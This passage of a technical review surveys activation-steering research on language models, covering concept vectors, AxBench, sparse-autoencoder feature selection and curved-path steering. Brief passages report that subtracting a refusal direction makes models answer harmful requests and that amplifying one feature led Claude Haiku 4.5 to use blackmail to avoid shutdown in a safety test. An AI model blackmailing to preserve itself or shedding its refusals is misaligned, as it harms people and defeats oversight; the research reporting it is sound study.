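with the weights αᵢ chosen so that the predictions match the labels. An activation that resembles the "afraid of marriage" examples gets a prediction near 1.

Next, the researchers find out which changes to an activation would change the prediction most. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is the vector that points where the prediction rises fastest from example i, and it is longer where the rise is steeper. They combine the gradients from all n examples into a new table:

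M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product. A small case shows why averaging the gradients directly can fail. Suppose activations have two numbers and the gradients at two examples are (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2). The large parts cancel out in the plain average, leaving (0, 0.2), which wrongly suggests that only the second number matters. The formula above gives a table with 1 and 0.04 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, is (1, 0), which correctly picks out the first number.

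The new M replaces the old one in the kernel. In the example, a difference of 1 in the first number now counts as a distance of 1, and the same difference in the second counts as only 0.2. The researchers retrain the predictor with these distances and repeat the cycle several times. The top eigenvector of the final M, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector for that layer.

The method steers the model by adding these vectors at every layer, with a negative strength to suppress the concept. The predictor can fit curved patterns, but the intervention is the same simple addition as in other steering methods.

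### What the 512 concepts showed

The *Science* paper covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News gives examples of each: fears (of insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), fondness for a place (Boston, Kuala Lumpur), and personas (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson). After the researchers turned up "conspiracy theorist" in a model that handles images, the model's explanation of the origins of the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth took on a conspiracy theorist's tone.

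According to UC San Diego, the method needed fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find a concept and steer a model towards it. In the 2025 version, 64 labelled prompts were enough for some concepts. The method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as in English, and it improved performance on narrow tasks such as translating code from Python to C++. The researchers also observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The method can also weaken a model's safeguards.

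Concepts can also be combined by adding their vectors. Beaglehole and colleagues steered models towards dishonest answers in Shakespearean English and in verse. Earlier researchers had reported that steering with sums of vectors failed. Beaglehole and colleagues also steered by degree, using product reviews with numerical ratings. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that both combining concepts and steering by degree should work.

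The benchmark counts a concept as steered if the model's responses are associated with it, so it measures the effect of steering more than its precision. Precision also matters less for the chosen concepts, because a persona or a mood is supposed to affect the whole answer. Golden Gate Claude was impractical because the bridge turned up everywhere, but an answer in the style of Ada Lovelace should sound like her throughout. Success with these 512 concepts is therefore weak evidence that steering would work for a concept somebody wants to change in only one place.

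### How much depends on the token

Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include one of the leaders of the *Science* work, found that the method was brittle. When they applied it to Llama 3.1 8B as in the earlier work, they could steer only 49% of the 512 concepts. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark where the assistant's reply begins: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The low success rate came from recording activations at the closing marker, as the earlier work had done. The table gives the percentage of concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer with vectors from each token.

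| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Places | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

For the right-hand column, at each layer the researchers chose the token with the highest attention to the added instruction, meaning the token that drew the most information from those words. They assumed the concept would be most active there.

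They also replaced the labels of 1 with a measure of the token's attention to the instruction in each prompt. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affect the answer to "What color is the sky?", so the two prompts shouldn't count equally as examples of the fear. With this change, they could steer more than 90% of the concepts. The full method reached about 95%.

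The model was the same throughout, so the rise from 49% to 95% came entirely from a better way of finding the vectors. Somebody who used only the closing marker would have wrongly concluded that Llama had almost no steerable fears. A failed attempt to turn a concept up or down is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Steering success rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because each rate depends on both the model and the extraction method.

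Davarmanesh and colleagues also used attention to find the layers where concepts were most active. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were mostly the middle layers, but steering worked best when the researchers changed all the layers. In tests with 25 concepts on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, steering about 70 layers worked best, and steering about half of the layers worked nearly as well. So adding the vector at every layer is a workable default for a small model but unnecessary for a large one.

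### The same vectors as detectors

If a vector represents a concept, it should also show when the concept is present. To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues measured how far an activation extends along the concept vectors at each layer, then trained a predictor on the combined measurements. They compared this method with using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to judge the same text.

With Llama 3.1 8B, their detector identified hallucinated answers in the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8% accuracy, against 65.2% for GPT-4o. A harder benchmark required sorting questions likely to provoke hallucinations into six kinds, and their best detector scored 70.2% on it, against 46.2% for GPT-4o. On a third benchmark, FAVA, the detector scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, too close to separate given the margins of error. The detectors also did better than GPT-4o on harmful and toxic content. On a test of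 truthfulness, they did better only when they used the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The comparison favoured the detectors, which had learned from labelled examples of the same benchmarks, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. Most of the detectors' advantage came from having those labels and access to activations. The recursive feature machine itself contributed little to the HaluEval result, since logistic regression, a standard linear method, reached 93.5% when the researchers combined its measurements across layers in the same way.

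When the researchers asked Llama to judge the HaluEval answers, it was right 60.0% of the time, but a detector reading its activations was right 93.8% of the time. This supports their view that models contain more knowledge than they express. Another possible explanation is that the false answers in the benchmark share a pattern of wording, which a trained detector would learn to pick up even if it had nothing to do with truth.

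*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (April 2026) compared the concept vectors with directions that two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, had learned for changing a model's output. It tested each direction as a detector on 11 tasks. The concept vectors were good for both steering and detection, whereas the fine-tuned directions were mainly good for steering. A direction can therefore change the output as intended without reliably showing when the model represents the concept, so successful steering alone doesn't show that anyone has found the model's own representation.

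### Changing a group of features at once

If a model spreads a concept over several features, changing one of them should control the concept less well than changing them all. Deng, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), using Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of about 16,000 features for each layer.

The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", followed by more examples and an unfinished sentence about China. In each layer, they kept the five most active features at every token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining linked features formed separate groups. Many groups were recognisable as a concept, such as China,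 or a relation, such as "capital city of".

Removing a group showed what it contributed. Asked for China's capital, the model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (10%). It still had the information that the answer should be a capital, but not which country's. Without the capital-city group, its most likely next words were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%.

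The researchers then removed one group and amplified another to see whether the model would answer a different question from the one in the prompt. For example, when they asked about China's language but removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered "English". They also swapped relations, such as capital for currency, and sometimes swapped the country and the relation together. For country facts, they repeated the test using only the feature whose removal had the largest effect.

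| Task and method | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one feature each | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words, whole groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, whole groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Control over country facts improved when the researchers knew the group. Failures fell from 17% to 4% for concepts, and from 25% to 10% when they changed both parts. Single features also worked quite well, so most of the control didn't depend on the rest of the group.

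Some of the gain may have come from changing more layers rather than from knowing which features belong together. The group for China stretched across nearly all the layers, while the single feature was in one. Comparing the group with one feature in every layer, or with equally large groups of unrelated features, would separate the two explanations. These groups also differ from the neighbourhoods on Templeton and colleagues' map. The China group contains parts of one concept, whereas the neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge contains other concepts, such as Alcatraz.

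Changes were more precise on the tasks where they succeeded more often. Removing the groups for country facts left the model's answers about other countries and about verbs almost unchanged, though accuracy in translation fell to 93%. Removing the verb groups reduced accuracy much more, to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other questions about verbs. When Deng and colleagues changed only the relation, they never got the model to give a synonym, an antonym or a past tense in place of what the prompt asked for. They suggest that such relations are too broad for a group of features that promotes particular words.

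When the researchers amplified the group for "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model wrote "sought" or "slid", so the group may have represented words beginning with s. Labels would not have prevented the researchers from misreading a group like this, because the labels were often wrong. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain. The researchers chose the final groups partly by hand, based on how the output changed when they removed each one, so they had to experiment before they knew which groups to use. With another kind of dictionary, which imitates the model's MLPs, steering worked in only about 27% of translation cases.

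### Following a curve

Some related concepts lie on curves, such as the months on a circle, so moving a model's activations in a straight line from one concept to another takes them outside the region where they normally lie. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in a setting where they could measure them exactly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had it predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities closely matched the distribution.

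For lists with averages between 300 and 700 and the same spread of 100, the model's activations lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to change the model's estimate of the average from 300 to 500 without changing its estimate of the spread. When they used the standard method, which adds half the difference between the mean activations for 700 and 300, the predicted average moved as intended, but the predictions also became much more spread out. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

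Using a map clearly improved precision here. Both methods could change the average, but only the curved path left the other property nearly unchanged. The researchers caution that they tested only numbers, because such a continuous scale is harder to find in ordinary language.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with words. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all the questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

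The straight path causes trouble because it passes near the centre of the circle. On a perfect circle of seven days, Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge. An activation there contains little information about any day. The midpoint of the curved path is still on the circle, between Wednesday and Thursday. In the experiment, the curved path moved probability through the days in order. The straight path made it jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, words unrelated to days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

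To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities, and calculated how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

which is 0 if they are identical. With two possible answers, for instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are at a distance of 0.11 from an even split. Added up along the path, the distance for days was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line. For ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Over the four tasks, outputs on the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to normal.

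Part of this advantage is built into the test. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so the model unsurprisingly names those days on the way. Both paths end at the same point, so the curve has no benefit for someone who only wants the answer "Friday". It helps with values between the labelled ones, such as an average of 525 in Sarfati and colleagues' lists. For days of the week, however, Gupta and colleagues found nothing meaningful between the labelled points.

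Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a test in the opposite direction, which partly answers the objection that the result was built in. They started from a natural sequence of outputs and had an optimizer search for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve as a target. The path it found resembled the curve more than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the curve, the path scored 0.77 for days and the line scored 0.42. The match was looser for ages, with scores of 0.47 and 0.24. The search covered only the 32 main dimensions of the space in which the researchers had fitted the curve.

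Their most useful result for control comes from an artificial task. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model learned the grid from the list, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the row of the predicted word and left the column nearly the same, while moving in another direction changed the column and left the row nearly the same. Straight-line steering again produced jumps. The researchers could change one property and preserve the other because they knew the shape of the whole group, which they could not have learned from any single direction.

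However, the researchers had also designed the grid, and in the other tasks they knew the order of the days, months, letters and ages in advance. Fitting a curve requires labelled examples along its whole length. Nobody has a comparable ordered list for deception or willingness to admit a mistake, so it is unclear what curve a developer would fit.

### Whether neighbouring features have similar effects

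A map of features would be more useful for control if features that lie close together also had similar effects on the output. A developer could then test one feature and know roughly what its neighbours do. The Claude experiments offer some anecdotal support for this, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the transit infrastructure feature both led the model to mention bridges. But the two features came from different dictionaries, and two examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

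In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (July 2026) examined a more basic question, whether a single feature has the same effect each time. They used three dictionary designs, each with about 65,000 features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. Then they calculated the average cosine similarity between the changes from different contexts. The average is 1 if the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. It is −0.33 if the feature pushes one way in two contexts and the opposite way in a third.

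Few features had a single consistent effect. The researchers distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, from features that help with an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. The effects of fixed-information features often had some structure but usually extended over several directions. The effects of operation features were mostly scattered, which makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another should raise a different score each time.

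Features with scattered effects could still have strong ones. In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels from the prompt, removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The first nine clearly caused the behaviour, but a developer could not use any of them to turn one particular output up or down.

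Hoang and colleagues compared each feature's effects across contexts, but didn't compare neighbouring features. The same feature often had different effects in different contexts. Since a feature's cosine similarity with itself is 1, the highest possible value, two features with a similarity of 0.8 can't be expected to have matching effects across contexts either.

Within a single context, neighbouring features could still have similar effects, depending on what later layers do with the difference between them. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44), whose similarity is 0.9. If the later layers ignore the second number, both features push the output the same way. If they multiply it by five, the effects are (1, 0) and (0.9, 2.2), whose similarity is only 0.38. The map shows the same distance in both cases because it is drawn only from the layer where the features lie.

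A direct test would take many pairs of features, remove each feature separately in the same contexts, and check whether features that are closer together have more similar effects on the output. It would also need to separate the two kinds of feature that Hoang and colleagues describe, since copying features could be close neighbours and still affect different words in every prompt. Until someone does this, a feature's neighbours are reasonable candidates to try next, but each needs its own experiment.

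## Comparisons of concept steering with simpler methods

Someone who wants a model to write about baseball can ask for that in the prompt. If that isn't enough, they can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the answers they want. Neither method requires knowledge of the model's activations. In early 2025, both did far better than sparse autoencoders in a direct comparison. In later work, autoencoders perform about as well as one kind of fine-tuning, but prompting still works better.

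### The AxBench comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark AxBench to compare these methods on the same task. It uses 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of dictionary features, and two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each method must make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions, such as "Write a poem". For the prompting method, an LLM writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the request.

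Another LLM then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept naturally. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, below their ordinary average of 1.33. If any rating is zero, the score is zero.

Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen collected show the effect. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking too much. The answer got 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other ratings, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, Gemma was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

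The table gives AxBench's average scores for the main methods. LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights, while LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and trains a small module that edits activations. The next three methods learn a single direction from labelled examples. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains the direction partly for its effect on the output. "Difference in means" subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The detection column gives the chance that a method scores a random passage containing the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would get 0.50.

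| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by detection | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

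A method would average about 0.17 if one answer in six scored 1 and the other five scored 0 because each got a zero on at least one criterion. LoReFT tied with prompting on the smaller model. Prompting scored higher than LoReFT on the larger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better. The other methods' scores changed much less than prompting's between the two models.

A good detector can be a poor steering vector. The probe was among the best methods at recognizing concepts but the worst at producing them. The last two rows show that when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the dictionary feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering didn't improve.

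AxBench also relied on automatic labels for features. If a label is wrong, the feature gets a low score for failing to produce a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, and the main replies to their work have focused on it.

### Choosing features by their effect

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*. They distinguished features that respond to a pattern in the text a model reads from features that have a recognizable effect on the text it writes. Few features did both strongly. A label based on the passages that activate a feature may therefore not describe how the feature changes the output.

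Arad and colleagues gave each feature an output score, which roughly measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the words most associated with its direction. Discarding features with low scores improved steering two- to threefold and made dictionaries competitive with some supervised methods.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, give an example of why choosing features by input can fail. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green" in similar passages and favoured words for green. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. But when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing that second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

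One of the two features connected to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other connected to later features for writing colour codes. Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections help predict a feature's effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer.

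The average score for the rankings could range from 0, if the right feature always came first, to 1, if it always came last. Guessing would get 0.5. Claude got 0.457 with only the passages that activated each feature. Adding the words each feature favoured lowered this to 0.446, and also adding its connections lowered it to 0.355. In a group of five, the right feature would then come in position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The connections helped, but Claude still often ranked the wrong feature first.

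The same problem arose in a safety test in which the model can resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Goel and colleagues tried several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally refuses to take part. Turning up one of them led the model to blackmail, and the others had no effect. Only that feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it.

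### Better labels for the same dictionaries

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels with human-labelled data. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, then looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag and inactive in others. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

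They steered Gemma 2 9B with each of these features on 20 instructions, at strengths from 100 to 575. For each feature, they chose the best strength using some of the answers and calculated the feature's score from the rest. They say AxBench had used one strength for every feature.

On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and dictionaries scored less than 0.2. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new labels, possibly because a simple topic such as "baseball" makes a clearer prompt than a typical automatic label.

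On the concept rating alone, dictionaries scored almost as high as prompting. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from fluency and following instructions, where the Beijing answer failed. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think this makes it less useful in a working product.

Some of the improvement came from selecting better features. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with random ones, keeping the original public labels for both. The selected features steered better even when the researchers left out the output score, which added only a modest gain. The random features scored about as low as in AxBench. If Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for the random features too, then tuning alone explains little of the improvement, and most of what selection doesn't explain came from the new labels.

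These results seem to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by what activated them did not help. A likely reason is that AxBench needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and could ignore tags with no good feature. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but there may not be one for the particular concept somebody needs. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of dictionaries for that model.

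The judge also made mistakes. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, Gemma rewrote a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse, and with a "Spain" feature turned up, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both 0 for the concept. Such errors penalize any method that produces something closely related to the concept instead of naming it, as steering may do more often than prompting. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that people's ratings are sometimes higher than the LLM judge's, but no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

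### Neurons and learned choices

Two later projects tried other ways of choosing what to amplify. Shone and Dunlap used the model's own neurons, which they had argued in part 1 are easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed. The fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream can serve as a steering vector without further training. To find suitable neurons, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to compare the desired behaviour with the passages that activated each neuron, an automated description of the neuron, and an interpretation of the vector it adds.

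These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. In AxBench, by contrast, dictionary features chosen by their labels did much worse than the trained method ReFT-r1. One possible reason is that Shone and Dunlap considered what each neuron adds as well as what activates it, much as Arad and colleagues recommend. But even the best trained steering vectors in AxBench scored well below prompting on the larger model, so a method can match trained methods and still steer less well than a plain-language prompt.

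The neurons also detected harmful text, generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore be useful until there are enough labelled examples to train a classifier.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) uses a second network to choose which features to amplify. At each token, this network reads Gemma 2 2B's activation and picks one feature from a dictionary of about 16,000. It learns by trial and error from a reward, such as whether the final answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct or acceptable answers on four tests.

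| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| BBQ (questions that invite stereotypes) | 60.2 | 65.9 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 41.5 | 49.1 |

Most of the improvement on MMLU came from correcting the format of Gemma's answers, which was sometimes wrong, rather than from better knowledge. When Cho and colleagues restricted the model to the letters A to D, its score rose from 51.5% to 55.2%. Steering with features then raised the score to 55.6%, while fine-tuning instead raised it to 55.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model brought it to 56.1%.

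The network's choice of features hardly mattered on HarmBench. Amplifying random features raised the score to 45.4%, and amplifying whichever feature was already most active raised it to 48.0%, close to the 49.1% from the network's learned choices. The starting score also varied by about 9 points between runs. The choice of features mattered more on BBQ, where amplifying random features reduced the score to 58.4%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can match or beat theirs with less computing power, and present their method mainly as a way to see which features affect an answer at each token.

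### Why the *Science* paper found the opposite

The February 2026 paper in *Science* reported that steering improved models' abilities more than prompting did. This result is hard to compare with AxBench's, which seems to contradict it, because the two studies used different tasks, methods and scoring.

AxBench's task suits prompting well, since an instruction to mention baseball is easy to follow. The *Science* researchers also tried to get models to do things that their training discourages, such as answering harmful requests. Simply asking usually fails, but someone with access to the model's activations can find the direction for refusal and subtract it. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who built on this work, find this direction by instructing the model to refuse harmless requests, which it readily does.

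The improvement in translating Python to C++ challenges AxBench more directly, since anyone can ask for a good translation in a prompt. But AxBench tests whether a model still follows an instruction while fitting in an unrelated concept, not whether steering makes the model better at a task.

Unlike AxBench's dictionaries, the *Science* method learned each concept from hundreds of labelled prompts. It also steered nearly every layer, whereas AxBench's steering vectors acted on only one. These differences could explain why it did better than dictionaries. Labelled examples alone can't explain why it beat prompting, because AxBench gave them to several methods that still did worse than prompting.

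The *Science* work and its follow-up also used larger models, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, compared with at most 9 billion in AxBench. In the *Science* work, larger models were more steerable. But in AxBench, prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while ReFT-r1 worked slightly worse, so a larger model doesn't necessarily give steering an advantage.

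The difference in scoring may matter most. The 512-concept benchmark counts an answer as a success if it reflects the concept. The guide to Beijing would probably pass, although AxBench gave it zero for ignoring the question. The 95% success rate on the 512-concept benchmark and the score of 0.17 out of 2 on AxBench therefore measure different things.

Davarmanesh and colleagues mainly compare ways of extracting concept vectors with one another, not with prompting. The obvious prompt to compare them with is the instruction they already use to extract each vector. To test whether the vector adds anything, one could put that instruction in the prompt instead of steering. The same judge could then rate both sets of answers, including on whether they address the question.

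### Whether understanding makes the difference

Even if steering beat prompting everywhere, this would not show that it worked because somebody understood the model. The difference in means is just a subtraction:

concept vector = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Calculating the vector requires knowing which examples contain the concept, but not which other concepts lie nearby or how later layers use the vector. The same is true of ReFT-r1 and largely true of the *Science* method, which learns the direction from labels. These methods depend on the concept having a usable direction, so their success supports part of the linear representation hypothesis, but it provides little evidence about the value of mapping a model's other concepts.

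A case from late 2026 shows how far somebody can get without a map. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights directly, and a widely read blog post presented this as a new kind of programming. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, written with Mikhail Belkin and others at UC San Diego, showed that the edit was equivalent to steering. For an activation x, it had the form

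new x = x + (s · x) v

where v is a fixed direction and s is a vector that sets how strongly to push, depending on the current activation.

The people who prompted Astra had mentioned repetition as a possible problem but hadn't said how to fix it. Astra checked the small model's answers and confirmed that it often got stuck repeating itself. It then calculated v from short pairs of texts it had written with and without repetition. These artificial examples worked substantially better than the model's real answers, and ZhiW and colleagues improved the result further by training s. The method started from a suspected fault and well-chosen examples, and needed no dictionary of features.

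The best evidence that understanding a model's internals helps people steer it comes from Shone and Dunlap and from Goel and colleagues. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what they do, so they did not need the labelled data that trained methods require. Goel and colleagues found that knowing how a feature connects to later ones made its effect easier to predict. In both cases, the useful information was how a unit affects the rest of the model. None of the comparisons in AxBench or the later papers tested whether knowing which features lie close together improves steering.

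Dictionaries may still be worth having for other reasons, such as revealing concepts that nobody was looking for. Jørgensen and Hansen think dictionaries are mainly useful for research. A feature's label might reflect a quirk of the texts a researcher happened to examine, and turning the feature up is one way to check the label.

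## Experiments in which steering fails or spills over

Turning a feature up is a fair test of its label only if turning it up further produces more of the same effect, which doesn't always happen. Steering can also go wrong because a label is inaccurate, because related concepts change along with the intended one, or because the steering is too strong. A better map of a model's concepts could fix some of these problems.

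### One vector for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do only one of four tasks, such as replying in a negative tone, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produce a different task on their own. Adding both at once made the model do a third task, unrelated to either.

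The first result contradicts the linear representation hypothesis's claim that a vector's length gives a concept's intensity. If that were always true, a longer vector would produce more of the same behaviour. The second contradicts the claim that concepts combine by addition, since the sum should have produced both behaviours together.

Ordinary network components can produce both effects. Suppose that a later layer responds to a vector added with strength s by computing

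r(s) = ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

A combination of ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with 0, can be 0 up to a steering strength of 1, rise to 1 at a strength of 2, and return to 0 from 3 onwards. Others could respond only near 4, 6 or 8, so one direction could trigger four behaviours at different strengths. For two vectors with strengths a and b, each either 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 0 for either vector alone and 1 for both, so a behaviour that depended on it would appear only when somebody added both vectors. These formulas are illustrations, and Hewitt's results don't show which mechanism the models use.

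One objection is that the model might never use these vectors on ordinary text. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, adjusting their numbers step by step until the model produced the desired outputs, and such a search covers a vast number of directions. In that case, the hypothesis could still be true of the directions that represent real concepts.

Hewitt replies that vectors from dictionaries, or from averages of activations, aren't clearly more natural, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments prove that exceptions exist, but not that a developer using a dictionary feature is likely to encounter one.

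### Labels that fit only some of the effects

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found similar behaviour in ordinary dictionary features. Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with one feature, several features together, or a random direction, each at a range of strengths. They used questions such as "What fascinates you?", to which small models often reply that they are AIs and have no feelings.

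In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was most active on such disclaimers. Turning it down to a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as its label would suggest. But it also raised the share of answers that used "we" more than "I" from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary was as varied as in normal answers, so this wasn't a sign of the text breaking down. Nobody had trained the feature to have both effects, which weakens the objection that only unnatural vectors have side effects like this.

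A feature with a similar label in Qwen3-1.7B gave a stranger pattern:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Turning the feature up to +500 often made the model replace the disclaimers with musings about thought and introspection. If the label described what the feature causes, the disclaimers should have remained. This case is less convincing than Gemma's, because only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength avoided repeated phrases and used a reasonably varied vocabulary.

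Other features behaved more simply. Turning up a feature for humans creating art raised the share of answers containing philosophical words from 50% to 99%, and turning it down far enough lowered the share to zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clean switch from one behaviour to another. They don't treat this as evidence that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style.

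A vector can also track a concept without doing much to make the model write about it. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts by taking the average activation for each concept and subtracting the average over all of them. Gangloff then compared these vectors with the directions that most increase the probability of the concepts' names. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarities were between −0.06 and 0.11, and most were about what unrelated directions would give. The average for emotions was several times larger than for mathematics, but still small.

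In a 32-billion-parameter model, steering moved the internal reading of the concept as intended for 48 of 53 concepts but hardly changed the text, so a developer who checked only the internal reading would have thought steering worked much better than it did. In the smaller model, the concept's name almost never appeared in answers to simple questions about other things, such as the number of seconds in a week. In passages about a narrower concept (for example, a tree, which is a kind of graph), steering towards the broader concept raised the frequency of its name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. An LLM judge could detect a single inserted sentence about the broader concept but not the effect of adding its vector.

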